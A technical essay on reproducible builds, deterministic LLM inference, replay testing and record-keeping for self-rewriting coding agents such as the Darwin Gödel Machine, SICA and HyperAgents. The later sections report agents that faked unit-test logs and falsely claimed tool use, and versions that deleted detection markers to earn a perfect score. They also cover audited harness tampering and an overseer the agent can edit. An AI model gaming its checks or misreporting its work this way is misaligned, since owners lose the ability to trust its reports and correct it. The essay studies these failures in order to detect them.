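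This gate compares each package only with its predecessor. That was a weakness in the score-based gates described earlier, because small losses could add up over many versions. It does less harm here because a package either reproduces or does not, but old failures remain until somebody repairs them.

With repro-threshold, a tool that Reproducible Builds presented in June, users can also stop a Debian system from installing a package unless a chosen number of rebuilders have reproduced it. The demonstration uses two rebuilders. Requiring both to agree means an attacker must compromise more machines, but one broken rebuilder can then block a legitimate update. Installation also fails if any of the package's dependencies has not passed. On Levsen's example system, 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible, so a strict rule would already block some packages. Levsen counts five or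 six rebuilderd instances for Debian and asked his audience to set up more, so that nobody has to rely on him alone.

Rebuilders can disagree even when there has been no attack. A user of Arch Linux, another distribution, found that its official rebuilder listed the text-search tool grep as reproducible while his own did not. The build downloaded translations from a remote site, so two builds matched only if they ran close together in time. The user proposed rebuilding packages at growing intervals, even after they pass.

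A readable comparison can also omit the cause of a mismatch. Gevers acknowledged in a follow-up that for some Debian packages the log shows only a different build ID, an identifier stored in the program. The underlying difference probably appears only in separate debugging packages, which the service does not compare. Investigating a change in reproducibility is still worthwhile because it can reveal an unrelated fault. In August 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that a regression in reproducibility had exposed an issue with the security policies of AppArmor, a Linux system that restricts what programs may do.

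### Nix, and software that has to rebuild years later

The package manager Nix builds software from recipes. *Lila* (2026), a paper on monitoring Nix builds, explains that each recipe specifies the whole software environment and has its own cryptographic hash, so changing a dependency produces a different recipe. This fixes the inputs to a build, but the output can still vary if the build reads the clock or depends on the order of files.

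Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, rebuilt 709,816 packages from snapshots of the Nix collection taken between 2017 and 2023. Over 99% still built, and between 69% and 91% were byte-for-byte identical, depending on the snapshot, with the share tending to rise over time. A longer study by the same researchers, which Reproducible Builds summarised in June, found that up to 93% were identical in 2024. Because the early rates were much lower under the same package manager, they conclude that exact recipes alone do not produce identical output. Dates were again a common cause of differences. The Debian and Nix studies cover different packages and periods, so Debian's higher percentages do not show that its method is better.

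The exact recipes make the most difference to whether old software builds at all. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, offers a contrast. In a study covered by Reproducible Builds (2026) in July, Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. Only 83% still built, and 94% of those were identical, so about 78% of the original set still passed. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the build failures. A publisher who wants to check an old anchor version therefore has to keep its dependencies as well as its source.

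Agent scaffolds are more likely to reach users as Python packages or containers (bundles of a program with its operating environment), and the figures for these are far worse. The July report also covers a study by Jens Dietrich and colleagues of 12,180 popular Python releases. Only 15.4% and 19.1% of the rebuilds from two automatic tools were identical to the published packages. The researchers then wrote a program that uses explicit rules to remove differences considered harmless before comparing. It accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source. Such rules reduce false alarms, but an attacker can exploit any difference they wrongly ignore.

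Oreofe Solarin sampled 2,000 public projects with a Dockerfile, the usual set of instructions for building a container. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in February that 56% of the projects produced a container, and 2.7% of those were reproducible without changes. Changing the build configuration raised the reproducible share to about 21%.

A reviewer who reads only a scaffold's source code could also miss an attack hidden in a Python package's cache files. Python saves a translated copy of each source file in a cache so that the program starts faster. Marc Ohm and colleagues, whose paper appears in the project's March report, showed that an attacker can put malicious instructions in the cached copy, leave the source file untouched and still pass Python's integrity checks. They found no malware in the cache files of the main public index, which about 12,500 packages include. Regenerating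 the cache from the source and comparing the bytes would reveal such an attack.

### What a rebuild would have shown about XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. In February 2024, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan, who had spent about two years gaining trust within the project, put a back door into version 5.6.0, and it was also in version 5.6.1. The back door altered OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, so that the holder of a particular private key could run commands on an affected machine.

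The attacker split the back door between two places. The project's public Git repository contained two compressed files of malicious machine code, which did nothing on their own. The altered build script that extracted and inserted the code was only in the release tarball, a source archive that the maintainer uploaded separately. The script acted only on certain Linux systems, and only when the standard packaging tools of the Debian or Red Hat families ran the build.

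If the builds were otherwise deterministic, the outcome of a check would have depended on which source the rebuilder used:

| Source of the rebuild | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The release tarball, built as a Debian package | The rebuild contains the back door and matches |
| The Git repository | The rebuild has no back door and differs from the shipped package |
| The Git repository, if the attacker had put the script there too | The rebuild contains the back door and matches |

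A rebuild from Git would have exposed the inserted code but would not have identified the two compressed files as malicious, because the source for both builds included them.

Even the mismatch might have been hard to interpret. In *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, Josefsson (2025) notes that release tarballs typically contain many files that are absent from Git, either copied from other projects or generated by tools. He considers two solutions. Distributions could stop building from tarballs that differ from Git, or developers could publish a recipe for making the tarball so that others can verify it. After the discovery, one packager wrote on a Debian mailing list (Debian, 2024) that he routinely compared tarballs with Git and had assumed other packagers had tools for this. He thought an automatic check might have prevented the exposure, but accepted that an attacker could put a back door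 directly in Git, where developers are at least used to questioning odd-looking changes.

In March 2026, Lucas Nussbaum announced debaudit, a service that covers this earlier step by checking whether Debian's source packages faithfully represent their original source or their Git repository. The result again depends on the choice of reference. XZ's maintainer had published the malicious tarball, so Debian's copy would have matched it. Only a comparison with the original developers' Git repository would have shown the extra script.

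For Python packages, even finding the right Git revision can be difficult. The July report describes VCAligner, a tool by Yan Li and colleagues that matches releases to revisions by their content. In a test on 2,984 packages, the usual method of matching by version label failed for about 15%, which left more than 10.3 million revisions to audit. Matching by content reduced the number to audit to under 65,000.

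Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the XZ back door through a side effect on behaviour that no test had been looking for, not by comparing files. While investigating a loss of performance on Debian's development version, he noticed that remote logins used too much processor time and caused errors in Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced the problem to XZ, and the back door became public on 29 March 2024, before most production systems had installed the affected versions.

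### Bootstrappable builds

A rebuild needs a compiler, which was itself built by an earlier compiler. Bootstrappable builds reduce the amount of unexamined binary code at the start of this chain. Developers start with a seed, a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte, and use it to build a slightly more capable tool from source. They repeat this with each new tool until they have built a modern compiler.

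Since 2022, GNU Guix has been able to start its builds from a 357-byte seed. The early stages build Mes, the small compiler that its developers checked with diverse double-compiling, and then tcc. According to a developer in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2025), tcc then compiles GCC 2.95, a very old version, using the small C library that comes with Mes. The chain has to pass through old compilers because tcc can build GCC only up to version 4.7; later versions need a C++ compiler. Somebody has to keep these old programs working on current machines. The method also replaces trust in one large binary with the need to read a lot of source code, and it does not check the kernel that runs the process.

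Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis, which he submitted around the beginning of January 2026, proposes a different starting point. Huberdeau (2026), in *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell*, presents pnut, a C compiler that can build itself and tcc from readable source files and any POSIX shell. A shell is the program that runs typed commands and scripts, and POSIX is the standard that many shells follow. The chain works as follows:

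1. Pnut exists as a shell script, which a person can read and any of these shells can run.
2. The script compiles pnut's C source into an executable compiler, pnut-exe.
3. Pnut-exe compiles tcc, from which the existing route leads to GCC.

A compiler generated the script in the first step, so somebody has to check it. pnut's *Releases* state that the script is 6,226 lines long and that an audit compared every line with the original C code in about ten hours. The developers also reproduced the script on two machines.

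This is circular because shells are usually written in C and need a C compiler. Huberdeau answers in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) that programmers have written many shells independently, so a user can run the chain with several of them and compare the results, as in diverse double-compiling. This is a good argument against a back door in one shell. As with the Mes check, it is weaker if GCC compiled all the shells, although a shared back door would have to make several quite different programs misread the same script in the same way.

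The method works only on Linux with Intel-type processors until pnut can generate code for others, according to *The Design of a Self-Compiling C Transpiler Targeting POSIX Shell*, a discussion on the NixOS forum. When Huberdeau announced the thesis in February, he was still packaging the steps from shell to tcc so that other people could reproduce his results.

### The cost of identical bytes

Most of the effort is human work. Levsen counts 4,347 reproducibility bugs fixed in Debian after twelve years of effort, with another 262 patches waiting. Someone has to explain each mismatch before anyone can dismiss it. GNU's *Reproducible Builds*, a chapter of the Mes manual, notes that a difference may turn out to be only a date or the builder's name, and that finding this out can take considerable effort.

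In a survey published in 2023, Piergiorgio Ladisa and colleagues asked 17 experts to rate defences against attacks on open-source software. Ten rated the usefulness of reproducible builds as very high, and twelve rated their cost as high. The sample is too small to give precise estimates, but the cost rating fits Debian's experience.

Kettle, a system by André Arko and Amean Asad that appears in the project's May report, is meant to avoid the second build. It runs the build inside a protected area of a processor, and the hardware then signs a record of the source, tools and output. Checking that signature is far easier than repeating the build, but the user has to trust the processor's manufacturer, whereas independent rebuilders can use hardware from different companies.

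## Rebuilding an agent framework from its specification

Source code leaves a compiler little freedom, so an honest rebuild can produce the same bytes. Developers have begun to let coding agents build software from English descriptions, which leave the builder many more choices. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) reports a small case in which the software was itself a coding agent.

### A coding agent rebuilt from 926 words

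The experiment had three steps:

1. Monperrus prompted a language model to write a specification of a coding agent. The document is 926 words long. It covers the agent's commands and settings, its handling of conversations, tools and errors, and the loop in which it calls tools and reads the results.
2. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, received this specification with the instruction "implement the spec in a single python file". It wrote a working program, agent.py, that needed no manual edits.
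3. The new program received the same specification and the same instruction, and wrote a second agent.py.

If F(s, a) is the program that agent a writes from specification s, then:

agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

Monperrus checked both programs by hand and found that they satisfied the specification. He compares the result to a compiler that reproduces itself. The comparison is loose, because Thompson's compiler reproduced its own bytes, whereas these two programs only satisfy the same specification. In *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, a blog post about the experiment, Monperrus suggests treating two agents as equivalent if they pass the same tests against the specification. Neither the paper nor the post reports such a test suite, the two agents' scores on coding tasks or a failure rate for repeated rebuilds. Neither reports a third generation, although the post claims that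 the sequence "converges immediately".

The paper reports that earlier or smaller models produced programs that were invalid or behaved incorrectly. It leaves open whether the method works for specifications of 10,000 or 100,000 words. Attractor, a similar project by the company StrongDM, has a specification of about 34,900 words, which Monperrus takes as evidence that longer specifications are workable, though harder to verify.

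He concludes that engineers should review the specification and treat the code as a build product they can regenerate on demand. This is appealing because one engineer can read the 926-word specification in under five minutes. But his own checklist for a complete specification includes checking whether it describes every tool call, API interaction and error condition in the generated code, and someone has to read the code to do that.

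Anything the specification leaves out is up to the builder. For example, the instruction "run the command in the marked block" does not cover a reply that contains two blocks. One rebuilt agent might run the first command and another might run the second, and both would satisfy the specification. Regenerating an agent can remove faults that accumulated over many edits, but the builder chooses again at every point the specification leaves open. It is safer to keep the generated code, record its hash and treat each regeneration as a large revision that needs checking.

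### What a version manifest should contain

Owners can match some parts of an agent exactly, even if a rebuild from English will not reproduce them.

| Part | What a hash can establish |
|---|---|
| Code, prompt files and tool definitions | The files are the ones somebody reviewed |
| Dependencies | Each package is the exact recorded file |
| Container image | The agent starts in the same software environment |
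| Model weights on the owner's machines | The model itself has not changed |
| Hosted model | Nothing, because the customer never has the weights |
| Sampled replies and live web pages | A saved copy is intact, but the next request may return something else |
| Accumulated memory | The agent started from the same snapshot, which the run may then change |

A provider can update a hosted model while the customer's own setup stays the same. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and it provides a system_fingerprint field to help customers track such changes. A new fingerprint is a good reason to repeat old tests, but an unchanged one is weaker evidence than a matching hash that the model is the same, because customers cannot compute the fingerprint themselves.

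A manifest is a file that records what went into one version. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for repeating agent runs, which calls for recording the task, model, prompt, tool definitions, parser, stopping rule and state of the environment, along with both the sampling settings the developer requested and those the scaffold actually sent to the provider. The record should also include the random seed, although reusing it does not guarantee that the service will return the same output.

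For comparing versions of a scaffold, a useful manifest would contain:

- the hash of every code file, prompt, tool definition and helper script, including scripts the agent wrote for itself
- the version and hash of every dependency, and the digest of the container image
- the model's full version name and any fingerprint, or, for a local model, the hash of its weights, the serving software, the number format and the type of processor
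- the sampling settings and the environment variables that tools can read
- the hash of the agent's memory at the start of the run
- the hash of the specification and of the parent version's manifest

The last entry links each version to its ancestors. If someone alters an old manifest, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in its child. The optimiser should not have write access to these records. If two versions have identical manifests but behave differently, the cause is something the manifest does not cover, such as a hosted model, a web page or chance.

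The post *reproducible agent trajectory*, published on Monperrus's website in July 2026, applies byte comparison to a finished run. A checker reapplies the agent's file edits to the starting version of the code and compares the resulting files with the committed ones. It also reruns every shell command and compares the output with the log. If the output differs, the command probably depended on something outside the log, such as an installed package or a network call. The post also claims that the first check can verify that an agent, and not a human, made the changes, but a person could write a log that replays perfectly.

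### Why the same request can return different text

Replies vary even at temperature zero because rounding makes a long sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it first gets 1004, which rounds to 1000. The same happens with each further 4, so the result is 1000. If it instead adds the first pair and the last pair separately, it gets 1000 and 8, which add up to 1008 and round to 1010. Real models use more digits, so the differences are far smaller, but they can still change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

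*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that the order of addition changes mainly because the batch size changes. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. If the batch is small, the server may split each sum between several cores of its graphics processor (GPU) to keep them all busy, whereas in a large batch each core can handle whole sums. The order of addition, and sometimes the reply, therefore depends on how busy the server is. A more common explanation is that the GPU works on many additions at once and they finish unpredictably. The article argues that this is not the main cause, because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical results.

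The remedy is to use batch-invariant calculation routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. These are slower because they cannot adapt to the load. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding them to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. In 50 trials of one prompt, normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs and deterministic mode gave one. The average slowdown was 34.35% with the two faster sets of routines, compared with 61.5% for the original version. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The slowdown can also affect other users. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that required deterministic output to ten ordinary requests forced the whole batch to use the slower routines, and throughput fell by 56%.

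Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, found that batch-invariant routines reduced throughput by up to 74% on larger models. CoRun keeps most of the fast routines and fixes the size of the calculation instead. The server processes each prompt separately, then generates replies in batches padded to a fixed size, 256 in their tests. This raised throughput by 15% to 324% over the batch-invariant method. With only one active request, however, CoRun was slower than that method once the padded size exceeded 64. It is therefore better suited to an owner comparing two scaffolds on hundreds of test tasks at once than to a person using a single agent.

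A setting labelled "deterministic" may not cover everything an agent does. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call inference deterministic if the same prompt and initial sampling state always give bit-for-bit identical scores, however the server schedules the work. They varied four things in SGLang and vLLM, another serving program: the batch, how the server divides a long prompt, the reuse of stored calculations, and whether the model has just generated the text or reads it back as part of a prompt. An agent's model constantly reads back text it generated, because each new request includes its earlier replies. On the small model Gemma3-4B, the deterministic modes of both programs produced mismatches in all four tests. On Llama3.1-8B, most configurations passed all four, but one SGLang configuration matched only 3 of 384 pairs in the test of generated text against prompt text.

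Qin and colleagues' own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they formally proved that it is deterministic under stated assumptions. It is slower than the normal modes, runs on a single GPU and does not guarantee determinism across different hardware or number formats. They also note that a program that always returns zeros would meet their definition, so determinism does not show that a model is working correctly.

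If inference and tools are deterministic, two equivalent versions of a scaffold will produce identical runs, so any difference must come from the revision. This makes the comparison far more sensitive, but it helps little in deciding whether a new prompt is better. Changing one word can alter the course of a run by chance, and repeating that run will only produce the same result. The owner still needs many tasks or many random seeds.

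### Replaying a recorded run

Replay tests a scaffold without calling the model. While the old, accepted version runs, a recorder saves every request that the scaffold sends to the model or a tool, along with the response. The tester then runs the old and new versions, answers their requests from the recording and compares the exact text of the requests. The tester should replay the old version first. If it does not reproduce its own recording, the requests probably contain a time or a random identifier, which the tester has to hold constant or mask before comparing the new version.

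Suppose the minimal agent's parser accepts several commands in one marked block, separated by line breaks. A revision changes the separator to a semicolon. The shell tool starts a new shell for each command, and the recording contains these three replies:

| Turn | Block in the recorded reply | Old scaffold's first request to the shell | New scaffold's first request to the shell |
|---|---|---|---|
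| 1 | `ls` | `ls` | `ls` |
| 2 | `cat README` | `cat README` | `cat README` |
| 3 | `cd tests; ls` | `cd tests; ls` | `cd tests` |

Replay reports a difference at turn 3. In a live run, the new scaffold would then send `ls` to a fresh shell, which would list the project's main folder instead of `tests`. Neither command would fail, so the model would receive a believable but wrong list of files. A recording without semicolons or multi-line blocks would not reveal the change.

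Replay can also test a repair. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records an agent's model calls, tool calls and routing decisions, and lets a developer run some of them live with new code while the rest come from the recording. In one of the paper's six incidents, an agent received a request for a trade of about $1,000 but sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The test gives the model's recorded order to the new trading tool and passes if the tool blocks it.

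To see what such tests would miss, the researchers made 192 small changes to the corrected tools. The tests caught 51 of them. Another 110 did not change the tool's decision on the recorded input, so no test based on these recordings could have caught them. The other 31 changed only details that the tests deliberately ignore, and the tool still blocked the unsafe action. When the researchers replaced the tools with their recorded outputs as well, the tests caught nothing, because the altered code never ran. The six incidents are short and use simulated models, so these numbers are not a detection rate for real agents.

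Chronicle stops with an error if the agent makes a recorded type of call more or fewer times than before. This would catch the new separator, which turns one shell call into two. Counting calls would miss a parser that takes the last block instead of the first, because the agent still makes one call but with a different command, so the tester also has to compare the contents of the calls.

The main weakness of replay is that one different request can make the rest of the recording useless. If the recording has a response to `cd tests; ls` but the agent sends only `cd tests`, no recorded response matches, and supplying the one for `cd tests; ls` would hide the fault. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore requires an explicit rule for requests that have no match. The tester can stop and report the difference, or continue with live calls, which will make the result vary from run to run.

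A third option is to restart at every turn. The tester loads the recorded conversation up to that point, supplies the recorded reply and compares only the next request, so a difference at turn 3 no longer hides another at turn 9. This works for testing the parser and the code that assembles the log, but it does not show how a run would have continued. Like other forms of replay, it is little help in testing a revision to the system prompt.

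### Why diverse double-compiling does not carry over

If an agent can write its own successor, a new form of Thompson's attack becomes possible. Monperrus points out that a compromised model, API endpoint or execution environment could affect every agent built with it without leaving a trace in the specification. He recommends fixing the model version, building in a controlled and fully logged environment, and keeping complete records of the runs. These measures help trace a problem afterwards, but they would not detect a model that was already compromised when the owner chose it.

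Diverse double-compiling for agents would mean rebuilding the agent with a second, independent agent and comparing the two versions byte for byte. One obstacle is that a model can write a different program each time it receives the same input. For a model on the owner's own machines, deterministic inference could make the same agent write the same program twice. But that only repeats the original build, and Thompson's compromised compiler passed that kind of check.

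The other obstacle would remain even with perfect determinism. A compiler's source code can fix its exact output for a given input, but an agent's specification does not fix which program the agent should write. Two correct agents could choose different variable names or divide the work between functions differently, so a byte comparison would reject practically every honest rebuild.

Independence is also harder to achieve. Most choices in the code come from the model, so two scaffolds that call the same model are not independent builders. The second rebuild needs a model from a different developer, preferably one that was not trained on the first model's output.

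In N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis described in 1985, separate teams write programs from one specification and the results are compared. Monperrus suggests using this to test the specification, by giving it to two engineers or two models and checking whether their programs agree on visible behaviour such as commands and output format. A disagreement reveals an ambiguity. For example, if one rebuild runs the first of two command blocks and the other runs the last, the specification needs to state which one to run.

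Agreement between rebuilds is weaker evidence. A back door like Thompson's would show up only if a tester tried the secret password. Ordinary faults can also escape, because independent programmers make some of the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found. Suppose two rebuilds each give a wrong answer on 1% of inputs. If their faults are independent, both are wrong on 0.01% of inputs, and comparing their answers exposes about 99% of each program's errors. If half the faulty inputs are common to both and produce the same wrong answer, the comparison misses half the errors. The overlap could be even larger between programs written by language models, which learn from much of the same public code. If the specification is wrong, every faithful rebuild will agree on the wrong behaviour.

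## The Darwin Gödel Machine and two relatives: agents that rewrite their own code

Monperrus's agent rebuilt itself from a written specification, so a reviewer could check the result against it. Agents that edit their own code to raise a score usually have no such specification, so their owners mostly have to work out what changed, and when, from records of earlier versions.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) presents the DGM, an early example of an agent that rewrites its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the DGM tests its changes on coding benchmarks instead.

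### How the DGM makes a new version

The DGM starts with one simple agent, which has a shell tool and an editor that can only view or overwrite whole files. The language model never changes. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The system draws a parent at random from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chances and a large number of working children lowers them, but every agent keeps some chance.
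2. A model diagnoses the parent's failures from its logs and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal by editing its own code, which produces the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it can still edit code, another 50. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two attempts 140 more.
5. The system adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, it discards the child.

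The last step is much less strict than the champion-and-challenger rule described earlier because, by design, a child can stay in the archive with a lower score than its parent. In the SWE-bench run, the ancestors of the best agent included two that had scored below their parents. When the researchers removed the archive and always edited the latest working version, one poor change made later improvements harder. The archive avoids that problem, but it also lets a faulty version become an ancestor.

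*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026), a paper on a later relative of the DGM, reprints the DGM's diagnosis prompt. The prompt includes the benchmark's hidden tests, which the agent does not see while solving tasks, so information about them could reach the next version through the proposal. The prompt's instruction to propose general improvements is meant to reduce this risk, but held-out tasks are still a better measure of the result.

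After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, so the figures measure what the loop added to early-2025 models. With newer models, even the simple mini-swe-agent now scores far higher.

The Polyglot result also shows why the final measurement needs tasks beyond the 50 that guided the search. The starting agent scored about 14% on both sets, but the best agent scored higher on those 50 tasks, at 38.0%, than in the final measurement. Some of the apparent gain was probably specific to the 50 tasks, or came from picking the highest of many noisy scores.

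### The removed markers

The DGM's agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool when they had not. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, describes an agent that wrote a fake log of unit tests running and passing. The log became part of the model's next input, so the agent continued as if its code had passed.

The researchers asked the DGM to fix this. They added markers to tool use, wrote a check that relied on those markers to detect false claims, and used the result as the score. Many of the new versions addressed the problem. Others deleted the markers, although the researchers had explicitly told the agent not to. One of these versions received a perfect score because the check could no longer detect false claims.

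Keeping the check out of the agent's reach was not enough, because the check depended on evidence that the agent's own code produced. In a safer design, the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent runs) would record every command. The check could then compare the agent's claims with a record the agent cannot edit.

Sakana AI credits the discovery to the DGM's traceable lineage. The archive stores every change, so a reviewer can compare a child version with its parent and see the deleted lines. A reviewer who read only the child's code would not notice the deletion without already knowing about the markers. The perfect score would not reveal it either, because an agent that had really stopped making false claims would get the same score.

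A copy of the original agent would have been enough to show that the markers had disappeared, but the archive is needed to find out which revision removed them, what proposal that revision was following and which later versions inherited the deletion. Somebody also has to read the archive, and the post describes this case as easy to detect.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, an agent that uses a simpler search. SICA also stores its earlier versions, but the best version so far always makes the next edit, starting from its own code. This gives one main line of descent with occasional dead ends.

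"Best" depends on speed and cost as well as accuracy. For each task, the utility is:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

The formula caps the cost at $10 and the time at 300 seconds, and a task that times out loses half its utility. Leaving timeouts aside, a version that cuts the average time from 150 to 75 seconds could solve 12.5 percentage points fewer tasks and still have the same utility. An owner who looks only at utility could miss a large loss of ability.

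SICA, running mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised its score on 50 SWE-bench tasks from 17% to a high of 53% over 15 revisions. Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early improvement to faster file editing, which matters a great deal under a five-minute limit.

SICA can edit its whole codebase, including its tools, its prompts and the code that supervises it. According to Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, a copy of the project's public description, the agent's directory also contains the benchmark definitions and the file that selects the models. The script that runs the improvement loop is outside that directory.

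The supervising code includes an overseer, a language model that by default checks the running agent every 30 seconds. It looks for loops and departures from the task, and can send the agent a message or cancel its run. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026), which studies how poisoned training tasks can contaminate all three systems in this section, also describes a review committee of language models in SICA. Such reviewers add some protection, but the overseer mainly checks whether a run is making progress, so it might not flag an agent that works steadily towards deleting a safeguard. The overseer is itself editable, so its owner would also need to check that each revision left it intact.

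### HyperAgents

The DGM's diagnosis procedure is fixed, so an agent can get better at carrying out proposals but cannot change how the system produces them. HyperAgents removes this restriction. Each version contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. The meta agent's first instruction is simply to modify any part of the codebase.

HyperAgents keeps the archive and chooses parents by a rule similar to the DGM's. If αᵢ is an agent's score, nᵢ is its number of working children and α_mid is the average of the three best scores, the agent's weight is:

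wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − α_mid))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

The chance of selection is this weight divided by the sum of all weights. If α_mid is 50%, an agent that scores 50% and has four children has a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 40% and has no children has a weight of about 0.27. The lower-scoring agent is more than twice as likely to become the next parent, so a new fault that lowers the score by ten points may still spread.

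One experiment shows how much the editing procedure matters. The researchers used agents that had evolved on paper reviewing and robotics to produce graders for mathematics solutions. Transferring only the evolved meta agent improved the grading score by 0.62 within 50 iterations, while transferring only the task agent improved it by 0.10. A change to the meta agent can therefore have its main effect many revisions later, in code that the meta agent wrote for another purpose. Looking only at the revision where a fault first appears could miss why the agent introduced it.

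Some evolved agents also began to keep their own notes. One set compares versions of an agent that predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. Between generations 64 and 66, accuracy fell from 61% to 52%, while the share of papers the agent predicted were accepted jumped from 53% to 94%. With about 100 papers per evaluation, chance could explain the fall in accuracy but hardly the jump in predicted acceptances. Tracking a specific behaviour can reveal a change that barely shows in the score. The agent used the notes to correct its prompt, but they are weak evidence for the agent's owner because they come from code that the agent can edit. Its performance tracker, for example, stores whatever score the calling code passes to it.

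| | DGM | SICA | HyperAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point for an edit | Any archived agent, chosen by weighted chance | The best version so far | Any archived agent, chosen by weighted chance |
| What can change | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | The whole agent codebase, including the overseer | The task agent and meta agent, including memory and logging |
| What stays fixed | Model, diagnosis procedure, parent selection, archive rules, benchmark | Model weights and the outer loop | Model, evaluator, task data, parent selection, number of iterations |

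The HyperAgents column describes the main experiments. A preliminary experiment also let the agent change how it selected parents. A fixed evaluator does not rule out tampering in any of these designs. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to audit published runs, and the model flagged at least one case of tampering in 63.1% of DGM iterations and 73.6% of HyperAgents iterations.

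### Which records to keep

To date a change and find its cause, an owner needs at least these records for each version:

- **Parent link:** the version it started from, and the version that wrote the edit if that was a different one.
- **Full diff:** every line added or deleted in code, prompts and settings. An agent's own summary might leave out a deleted marker.
- **Scores:** the result for each task and each run, with the list of tasks. In the DGM's archive, one agent's score may cover 60 tasks and another's 200, so the averages are not directly comparable.
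- **Raw logs:** the model's replies, tool calls and outputs, with times, saved by software that the agent cannot edit.
- **Evaluator version:** a hash of the scoring code, its settings and the tasks.

If a score changes, the owner can first run one fixed evaluator over the saved logs of both parent and child. If the difference disappears, the scoring had changed; otherwise, the cause could be the revision, chance or something outside the scaffold. For example, a slow model server could push more of SICA's tasks past the time limit, which would be visible in the logged times. Rescoring would not have exposed the removed markers, because the child's logs no longer contained the information needed for the check, so the diff was needed to find the removal.

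SICA's files cover much of this list. Each numbered version has a directory with its code, its result on every problem, detailed traces and logs of the improvement step. The numbers give the order in which the versions appeared, but a version's parent is not always the one numbered just before it, so it is still useful to record the parent separately.

The raw logs become more valuable with time. Roesner and Kohno note that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which carried out the DGM's edits, has since been deprecated. Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody can rerun an old version of the agent with its original model, so the saved logs are the only direct evidence of how that version behaved.

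### Searching a lineage by bisection

Bisection can find the version where a change first appeared, using few tests. An engineer starts with an early version that behaves correctly and a later descendant that does not, then tests the version halfway between them. The result shows which half contains the change, and the engineer repeats the process on that half.

Suppose the parser from the first section runs the first command block in version 0 and the last one in version 16. The engineer gives selected versions a fixed reply with two blocks:

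| Version tested | Block it runs | Revisions that could be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | First | 9 to 16 |
| 12 | Last | 9 to 12 |
| 10 | First | 11 or 12 |
| 11 | Last | 11 |

Four tests identify revision 11, whereas checking every version in order could take 15. The versions must all lie on one line of parent links, but most of the DGM's archive may be side branches that the final agent never inherited from.

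The parser test has no noise. Suppose instead that the only symptom is a lower score, because revision 11 reduces the expected share of solved tasks from 50% to 40%. The engineer runs each selected version once on 50 tasks and counts it as bad if it scores below 45%. The earlier calculation assumed a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which would be about 4.7 points on 50 similar tasks. Each test is wrong about 15% of the time, so all four are right only about 53% of the time.

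A single wrong test result permanently sends the search into the wrong half of the revisions. If version 8 fails by chance, the engineer will look for the cause in revisions 1 to 8. Versions 4, 6 and 7 will probably pass, so the engineer will wrongly conclude that revision 8 caused the failure.

Averaging five runs of each version raises the chance of finding the right revision to about 96%. For a smaller drop of three points, like the one Anthropic found, single runs would find the right revision about 15% of the time. Reaching 96% would take about 54 runs of each selected version, or 10,800 task attempts in total.

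Scores for individual tasks can reduce the testing this requires. If the early version reliably solves a certain task and the late version reliably fails it, the engineer can run just that task at each step. Before concluding that a revision caused the change, the engineer should compare it with its parent in fresh runs, then undo only the suspected edit and see whether the behaviour returns to normal.

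Bisection also assumes that the behaviour changes once and stays changed, but scores in these systems go up and down. From version 9 to version 15, SICA's SWE-bench scores were 47%, 46%, 44%, 44%, 27%, 53% and 51%. Version 13 finished a feature meant to save tokens by showing less text around each edit, but average use rose from 0.26 to 0.29 million tokens per problem and the score fell by 17 points. With the noise assumed above, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. The drop is probably real, but it is the largest in 15 revisions, so chance may have contributed to it.

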